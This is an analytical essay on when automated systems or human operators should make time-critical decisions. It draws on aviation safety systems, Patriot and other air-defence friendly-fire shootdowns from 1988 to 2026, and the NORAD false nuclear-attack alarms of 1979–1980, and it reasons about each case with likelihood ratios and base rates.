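### When a short time window favours the machine

The three cases differ in how much time people had, how much harm a false activation could do and how good the evidence was.

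| | Aborted takeoff | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time window | One or two seconds near V1 | The last seconds before impact | Little urgency to act, but only seconds to correct a false activation |
| Cost of a false activation | Small at low speed, possibly fatal near V1 | Usually an interrupted mission | Repeated dives, fatal in two flights |
| Independent evidence | Other instruments, if there is time to check them | Predicted path, terrain data and the pilot's failure to pull up | None, because it used one sensor |

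Other airliner safety systems leave the final action to the crew, who usually have more time. A ground-proximity system gives its most urgent warning 20 to 30 seconds before a possible crash, according to Inagaki's 2005 paper. The mid-air collision-avoidance system gives its instruction 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. Even that much time may not be enough. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew followed its system's instruction to descend and the other descended despite its system's instruction to climb.

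People can also choose the right action and still carry it out badly. In 1995, an airliner crew near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a ground warning but forgot they had extended the speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft. Inagaki suggests that a computer could have retracted them when the pilots demanded full thrust. The computer would be unlikely to retract them by mistake, because pilots rarely want full thrust and speed brakes together.

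When there is too little time for a person to approve an action, the choice is between letting the machine act and never acting. Letting it act is better only if its likelihood ratio is high enough, given the base rate of real emergencies and the harm that false alarms and missed emergencies would do. Any alarm must pass this same test, so a lack of time for human approval doesn't by itself justify automation.

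The case for Auto GCAS is strong under this test because a needless pull-up usually does little harm, a crash kills the pilot and destroys the aircraft, and the evidence just before impact is very good. The case for the original MCAS was weak because a false activation could kill everyone on board, while a failure to activate when needed usually left the crew with an aircraft they could still fly. Near V1, the computer is instead useful because it prevents a person from taking a dangerous action too late.

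Engineers could also test Auto GCAS thoroughly before relying on it. By 2009, more than 40 pilots had taken part in its development, and the test aircraft had made over 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight, according to NASA's slides. By contrast, an international panel found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function during certification, AVweb's *Review Panel* reported.

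## Air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and errors by human crews

The crew of an air-defence battery may have about a minute to respond to a threat, compared with a second or two for a pilot who gets an engine warning near V1. A minute is long enough for a person to approve or refuse a launch, but often too short to find out whether the target is hostile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, and it is still debatable how much of the decision to fire the crews made themselves.

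### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station for the crew. The radar tracks an object, and the computer classifies it by how it flies and whether it replies to a coded radio signal from the Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system. Equipment on friendly aircraft replies automatically. The crew see a symbol for the type of object, consider any information from other units, and apply their rules of engagement, the orders on when they may fire.

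Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the battery's two modes. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the launch, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which is level 6. In either mode the crew can abort a missile in flight.

The Patriot has an automatic mode because intercepting a ballistic missile takes too many steps for a person to direct in the time available. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the Patriot since the 1970s, learned from one of the system's engineers that the logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Planners would accept almost any risk of error in Safeguard because the war it was meant for would be so terrible. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where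 friendly aircraft fly, and its automatic rules handled ambiguous tracks badly. Operators also had few ways to influence what the computer did once the mode was on.

When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. After crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it. Hawley urged caution in 1992, without success.

### The Tornado

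Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight at them on their display. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

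The British board of inquiry found failures at almost every step, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

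The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The equipment had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The Patriot battery could send only the encrypted challenge, because nobody had loaded the simpler code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq also used. The battery's main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew talked to headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF if they had had that picture.

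The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, just as a short delay gives an implanted defibrillator new evidence. But people who think a missile is about to hit them have a strong reason not to wait.

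The computer had already used the missing IFF reply to classify the track, but the silence must have looked like further confirmation. Anyone who treated the symbol and the silence as separate evidence was counting one failure twice. Silence was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because friendly aircraft with faulty equipment don't reply, just as missiles don't. If, for illustration, 5% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, silence multiplies the odds that a track is a missile rather than a friendly aircraft by only 20. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that encrypted IFF performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

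*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British board accepted that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among the causes because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

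### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a human check by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley says investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

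A person was formally in the loop, since no missile could be fired without the order, but the officer did not realise that the order amounted to permission to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and a clear case of hindsight bias.

The public findings were much less detailed. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two Patriot batteries had taken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the summary did not explain how. Because the batteries use the same kind of radar and software, the same interference could mislead both, so the second battery's identification was not independent confirmation of the first. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military took more than 20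 months to release the findings. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers personally responsible.

False tracks appeared on other days too. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, saw operators trying to work out whether the missiles on their screens were real, according to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The same report describes an F-16 pilot who learned that a radar had targeted the aircraft, assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery.

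### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the war, and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. The Patriots engaged all nine. Eight interceptions clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did.

| | Patriots fired | Patriots did not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening ballistic missiles | 9 | 0 |
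| Friendly flights | 2 | about 41,000 |

Patriots fired on about one in 20,500 friendly flights, yet two of their eleven engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. They were about 20,500 times as likely to fire on a missile as on a friendly flight, a far higher likelihood ratio than that of the bank's fraud software. But friendly flights outnumbered missiles by more than 4,500 to 1, so when a Patriot fired, the odds that its target was a missile were only 4.5 to 1.

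The error rate looks even smaller when measured against every occasion on which a battery observed a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 batteries deployed, there could have been millions of these occasions. By the rule of three, it would have taken about 61,500 flights without an error, more than the whole war produced, to show beforehand that fewer than one friendly flight in 20,500 would come under fire. But exercises had already shown that IFF performed poorly.

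Odds of 4.5 to 1 justify firing on average, unless shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. But all nine real targets were ballistic missiles, and the only supposed anti-radiation missile that a Patriot engaged was the Tornado. The computer's high success rate against ballistic missiles was therefore no reason to trust it to identify anti-radiation missiles, which hardly ever appeared.

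The Defense Science Board thought that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. A simple calculation supports this. If the same system, with the same error rate, faced 100 missiles and only 1,000 friendly flights, it would shoot down a friendly aircraft in about one in 20 such battles, while stopping most or all of the missiles.

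Planners can also change the number of friendly aircraft that a battery detects. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Tornado had followed the published route, but the procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

None of this shows how the computer would have performed alone. Operators may have rejected other false tracks, and without a count of those, nobody can say how many other shootdowns the crews prevented, if any.

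### Iran Air 655

People with much more control over the decision to fire have made deadlier mistakes. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

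Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation, which compared the crew's accounts with data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. Several crew members remembered the aircraft descending towards them, but the recordings showed it climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian IFF code. One operator had reported a military code. It may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the equipment set to the airfield's distance after the airliner moved on.

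The investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted its data. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and Fogarty found that he had acted reasonably on the information his crew gave him.

The display made this mistake easier to make. Aegis did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen during a gun battle. A program comparing the same readings would have reported a climb, because the crew's expectation of a dive would not have affected it. It might still have recommended firing, since a climbing aircraft can be hostile and the airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

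### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had kept its airspace open to airliners.

Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board found in its final report, published in March 2021, that the air defence unit's crew had failed to realign the system with north after the unit moved. The directions on the operator's screen were therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees, and an airliner leaving the airport seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, the operator fired without the approval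 from a superior that the rules required.

This account comes from Iran, which fired the missiles, and Ukraine and Canada objected that it left out much of the explanation. In 2021, a Canadian government team found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but it held senior Iranian officials responsible as well as the operator.

If Iran's version is right, the approval rule might have saved the airliner had the equipment enforced it. The operator could fire without permission, so losing contact with a superior removed the check. If the launcher had required a code from headquarters, the same communications failure would have prevented the launch. But a unit with such a lock could not defend itself when an enemy jammed its radio, which may be acceptable near a busy civilian airport but not at the front.

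### Mistaken shootdowns since 2024

Newer equipment has not removed the problem. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile reached the aircraft. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

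According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Navy's investigation blamed "expectation and false belief" that the identification equipment (IFF) was working. IFF had been failing for weeks, as had Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Link 16 was down for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown. People on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the system listed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

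The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having technical trouble, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. One Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault also affected other ships, and another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting the Aegis system's deficiencies.

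Even so, the investigators judged the captain's decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". They called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The Navy relieved the captain of command about a month after the shootdown. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises people over equipment. It cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

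The largest recent loss happened on 2 March 2026, local time, during the American war against Iran. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members ejected safely, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, did not say what had fired on them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that unnamed people familiar with the incident suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If they are right, a pilot probably made the error, not a ground battery. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that the mistake was perplexing, since pilots learn to challenge an aircraft electronically and then identify it by eye if it does not answer.

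On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CENTCOM's preliminary findings, reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The available details don't show how far the attackers in either 2026 case relied on automated identification, but both cases show that misidentification is not limited to Patriot batteries or their automatic mode.

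### Speed against meaningful control

The best argument for automation is that some attacks leave no time for a person to approve the response. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a human in the loop can work less well than none, and gives the example of ship defences that have to respond at superhuman speed. When a missile is skimming the sea towards a ship, a person's approval would come too late, just as it would when an unconscious pilot is about to hit the ground.

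That argument is sound for a heavy missile attack but much weaker for Iraq in 2003, where nine missiles arrived in a month. The crew also had a minute as the Tornado descended, and waiting a little longer would probably have been enough to prevent the shootdown. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training, even though it expected future wars to be harder, with batteries facing missiles and aircraft at once. A battery could reasonably leave ballistic missiles to the computer but require more evidence, or a person's approval, before firing at anything that might be a friendly aircraft.

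Critics doubt that such approval means much. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems with automated features and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that operators have gone from actively controlling these weapons to passively supervising them, in roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". The machines are too fast and complicated for operators to deliberate, and each new automated function leaves operators less to decide. Bode and Watts also worry that militaries now treat this reduced role as normal, which could weaken any future treaty on autonomous weapons.

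In their view, operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system selects targets and where it goes wrong, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choice and call off the attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not meet most of these conditions. They had little training in false alarms, could not see the wider airspace and had been told to trust the system. Their approval was close to nominal, even though they pressed the button.

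The criticism fits the other cases less well. The crew of the Vincennes had several minutes to read the correct altitude, yet they reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. The operator who fired at Flight 752 exercised far too much control. Giving people a larger role would not have prevented either disaster unless they also had better information or were more willing to doubt their beliefs. Bode and Watts themselves say that even stringent training is "not a panacea".

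### What a second look adds

Suppose an operator sees only the computer's label and approves 99% of the launches it proposes, whether the target is a missile or a friendly aircraft. Because approval is equally likely in both cases, its likelihood ratio is 1. It gives no further evidence about what the target is and only delays the launch. Laboratory studies of automation bias suggest that people often accept a machine's output this way, and the Patriot crews had been trained to do so.

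Now suppose the operator can ask an air controller who recognises 95% of friendly aircraft. The operator still approves 99% of launches against real missiles but only about 5% of launches against friendly ones. This prevents most of the mistaken shootdowns and gives the operator's approval a likelihood ratio of about 20, entirely because of the controller's information.

In several of these cases, somebody nearby had the right information. The Truman was bringing its own jets in to land, and controllers in Tehran had cleared Flight 752 for take-off. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate near the Vincennes, was watching the airliner that the Vincennes shot down and had decided that it was not a threat. A crew with a minute to spare could have used this information if they had received and believed it. So could a computer with a reliable link to the same sources, but if the link failed without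 warning, the crew or computer would be as badly informed as the crew of the Gettysburg.

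## False alarms of nuclear attack, 1979 to 1983

A Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, but American officers facing a nuclear alarm in 1980 usually had time to check it. A missile from a Soviet silo would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, though one from a submarine near the coast would have arrived much sooner. The officers also had several kinds of sensor to check an alarm against. They needed both the time and the sensors in November 1979 and June 1980, when their screens showed large Soviet attacks that were not happening. A Soviet warning system also gave a false alarm in 1983.

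### The American warning chain in 1980

After the June alarms, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how the warning system worked. Satellites would detect the heat of the missiles' engines shortly after launch, giving the first sign of an attack. Radars would then track the missiles. The PAVE PAWS radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, would find them within minutes. An older network, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, would find missiles from Soviet silos several minutes later.

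The data went to four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, received data from every sensor. It sent its analysis to the other three: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's backup centre in Maryland. These three also had direct feeds from the satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars, so their officers could compare NORAD's analysis with what those sensors were detecting. Data from the other radars reached them only through NORAD.

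When something looked suspicious, the four posts discussed it in a conference call. These calls had three levels, and Hart and Goldwater counted the calls at each level between January 1979 and June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
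| Threat assessment conference | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

The routine conferences, about seven a day, dealt with natural heat sources that resembled a missile launch and with changes to the sensors. A conference took little effort, so it made sense to set the satellites to report anything doubtful, just as designers set a cockpit alert to go off easily when a pilot will check it. The possible threats came up about twice a week. No president had ever had to join a missile attack conference.

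### What 147 false alarms can prove

None of the 147 possible threats was an attack. By the rule of three, this record shows only that fewer than about 2% of such alarms are real (3/147). If the action threshold for launching missiles is near 99%, one such alarm can't justify a launch. But the alarm shouldn't be ignored, because a 2% chance of nuclear attack would easily justify waking the president. The calculation also treats all alarms as equally likely to be real, although an alarm during a crisis is more likely to be real than one on a quiet night.

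Officers who were confident that an alarm was false therefore had to know something besides the record. The best evidence was that sensors that should have detected an attack had detected nothing. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 2% and the satellites would miss a mass launch one time in 100. If they detect nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 5,000. If the radars would also miss an attack one time in 100, for unrelated reasons, and they too detect nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 500,000.

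Ground radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so at first their failure to detect one is little evidence that an alarm is false. If satellites detect no launch, that is useful evidence almost immediately, but only if the alarm came from another source.

### Why the system used two kinds of sensor

Hart and Goldwater call the cross-check between satellites and radars a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the warning system. Engineers call it dual phenomenology, because the two kinds of sensor detect different physical phenomena and so tend to make different mistakes. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The moon could not have triggered the same alarm from a satellite that detects the heat of rocket engines.

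Satellites and radars will rarely give false alarms at the same time. Suppose half of the possible threats came from satellites and half from radars, or about 49 a year from each. If they happened at random, a satellite alarm and a radar alarm would fall within ten minutes of each other about once in 11 years. To be convincing, the two alarms would also have to agree on where the missiles came from and where they were going, which would be much rarer.

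Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree also increases the chance of missing an attack and delays the decision. If each kind detects 95% of attacks, independently of the other, both will detect only about 90%. The National Security Archive reports that satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning, while the older radar network gave about 15. An officer who waited for the radars could lose half of the time available.

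On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon brought William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, into the conference call at 4 a.m., and he described the alarm the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). Strictly, the Pentagon's duty officer should have brought Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs into a higher-level call. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted time of impact passed.

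The radar had detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. That confidence was justified in that the radar was tracking a real object, but it was little help in judging whether the object was a weapon. Odom added that Carter could have joined the call instantly, but the data would have been too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision.

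Soviet forces set off an alarm in March 1980 when they launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. The possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. Satellites and radars could both have correctly confirmed the launch without settling the alarm, because officers still had to track the missile for longer to learn where it was going.

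### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, and the same attack appeared on screens at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon. The simulation was meant to be realistic, so NORAD's staff could not tell from the display alone that the attack was false.

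In a memorandum attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter how officers found out that the alarm was false. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that their direct feeds did not match the display. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles supposedly on their way. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began.

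A brief Air Force history, *November 9, 1979*, says that eight minutes passed between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way, and that the data ran for only three minutes. When the officers reached this firm conclusion, a missile launched from a silo would still have had most of its flight time remaining, but one launched from a submarine might have had none.

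Ten fighters took off to defend against an attack. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without him on board. Accounts conflict on what the nuclear forces did. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave NATO allies the same account. Brown had reasons to play down the alarm, but his memorandum is probably the better evidence because it was secret, written within two weeks and intended for the person he could least risk misleading.

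Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure in four months of tests. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, though the alarm is commonly blamed on someone loading the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request was turned down for lack of money. After the alarm, the Air Force paid $16 million for a test centre outside the mountain, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

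Test data was mistaken for real data twice more before that centre opened. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a radar's computer mistook a simulated target for a real one on 5 March 1980. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. No forces reacted in either case. NORAD had told everyone involved about the second test 72 hours in advance and kept a voice line open between the command posts, so they recognised the mistake immediately. The advance notice took almost no effort and gave them independent evidence that the data came from a test.

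### June 1980: the chip that wrote 2s

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so different command posts received different numbers. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed no missiles, and its officers could not see what the other posts were receiving.

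The fault first appeared on 28 May. For six seconds, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, while the backup centre's display showed 9,000. Officers recognised this as an anomaly and did nothing except start a technical investigation.

The alarm on 3 June lasted more than half an hour. The times below combine the NORAD chronology in Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980) with the intervals Brown gave Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Hart and Goldwater put the start about a minute later.

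| Eastern time | On the screens | What officers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC: 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 | SAC called NORAD, which had detected nothing |
| 2:27 | SAC's display soon cleared | SAC ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines, then to shut them down but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 missiles from silos | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 missiles from submarines | |
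| 2:39 | Pentagon, soon afterwards: 220 missiles from silos, all supposedly landed already | The Pentagon convened a missile display conference |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon raised it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:57 | | The Pentagon ended the conference |
| 2:58 | | SAC ended its alert |

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and the information differed from post to post. Brown added that the same boards displayed both the sensors' reports and the computer's output, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

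The fault was easier to recognise because it was random. If the chip had sent every post the same plausible number, the displays would have agreed, as they did in November 1979. Their agreement would have been little evidence of an attack, because all the displays depended on one message from NORAD. The officers would have had to rely on the direct feeds from the sensors, which had been enough to identify the false alarm in November.

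NORAD then put its computers back into the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The false warnings returned on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the backup centre's showed 2,020. SAC again ordered crews to start their engines. The Pentagon convened a missile display conference two minutes after the first false display, and NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), which Odom's office produced the same day, records that the alarm stayed below that level.

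Investigators concluded that the chip was to blame, although a fault that writes 2s does not obviously explain displays of 9,000 or 6 missiles. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the statement.

NORAD changed the line-check messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and gave its officers a display of what they were sending. It also added software that checked each outgoing message against the original data. These changes dealt with the known fault but could not prevent every other kind of fault. In 1985, GAO found that NORAD's warning system was still producing false reports.

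### Starting engines and launching missiles

SAC's officers started the bombers' engines even though they had good reason to think the alarm was false. This can be sensible because a needless start wastes some fuel and disturbs the crews, while waiting during a real attack could lose the bombers on the ground. If losing them would be 10,000 times as bad as a needless start, then starting the engines is justified whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 0.01%. An officer who is 99.9% sure that an alarm is false should therefore still start them.

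Launching missiles is at the other extreme, with a threshold of about 99% in the earlier example of a rare catastrophe. The same alarm can therefore be strong enough to justify starting engines but far too weak to justify a launch.

Hart and Goldwater similarly distinguished the order to the bomber crews from a decision to attack. They called the order "prudent" and noted that senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps before sending the aircraft on an attack. Crews can shut down their engines and commanders can recall bombers in flight, but no one can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

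Reversible steps can still be dangerous if the other side sees them. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond, setting off a chain reaction. One official could only express hope that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's. A needless alert therefore carries a small risk of provoking the other side, and that risk grows during a crisis.

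One alert can also trigger others without anyone deciding they are necessary. On 3 June, the Pacific Command's aircraft took off because the Pentagon had convened a threat assessment conference, not because its crew had seen evidence of an attack. According to Hart and Goldwater, it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. It then stayed in the air for several hours.

SAC originally told its duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of an attack. After June, it required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors. According to Budura's chronology, SAC would now wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensor data showed an attack. The comparison took little time, so SAC reduced needless alerts while giving up very little protection. Doctors made a similar trade when they programmed defibrillators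 to wait a few more seconds.

### How much the human operators contributed

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. In their view, the United States had not come close to nuclear war. Brown likewise told Carter that "human safeguards" had worked well, and promised to reinforce them.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces who reconstructed the June alarms from declassified records, is more critical of the officers. They had satellite and radar data showing no attack, but kept responding to a screen full of random numbers. NORAD had told SAC within about three minutes that its sensors had detected nothing. The Pentagon still convened a conference 11 minutes later, and raised it to a higher level 10 minutes after that. Hart and Goldwater explain the second step as a way to end the incident and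 make sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig finds too generous.

Podvig is more critical of the response to the second alarm. On 6 June, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft even though everyone knew the system had been producing false warnings, and it kept the alert going for about 13 minutes after the conference had ended. Podvig thinks officers followed the checklists instead of their own judgement. The procedures were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any moment, and they included no way for officers to report that they did not trust the display.

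The chronology supports Podvig's claim that the alerts continued for too long. It also supports the senators' claim that the officers were never close to a launch, since nobody convened a missile attack conference. Following the checklist did little harm in June because the next steps on it were reversible. The same habits would have been much more dangerous with a checklist that led to a launch.

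People caught the error, but a simple program could also have caught it within seconds by comparing NORAD's message with the satellite feed. Under SAC's new rule, officers had to make almost exactly that comparison. A program might also have avoided sending the crews to their aircraft, because pressure to complete a checklist would not have affected it.

But programs can also fail to catch a known fault. After 3 June, NORAD installed software to detect a repeat of the error, and it did not stop the false warnings on 6 June. The officers had noticed on 3 June that the numbers made no sense, although nobody had prepared them for a chip that wrote 2s. The sensors had detected no missiles, which gave the officers a reason to be confident that the warning was false. Their ability to recognise an unexpected kind of error is the best evidence in these cases for keeping people involved.

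Four threat assessment conferences are also too few to show that people are reliable. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, four conferences without a disastrous mistake show only that the chance of one at each conference was below about 53%. Nobody thinks the danger was that high, because a launch required many further steps, but this confidence comes from knowing how the system worked rather than from its record.

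The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same false alarms could have been more dangerous in other circumstances. During a Soviet missile test, for instance, satellites would have detected real launches while the screens showed an attack. The Soviet training launches in March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed. Sagan also thinks officials were too quick to blame a cheap chip or one person's mistake, when the alarms were evidence of deeper problems in the command system's design.

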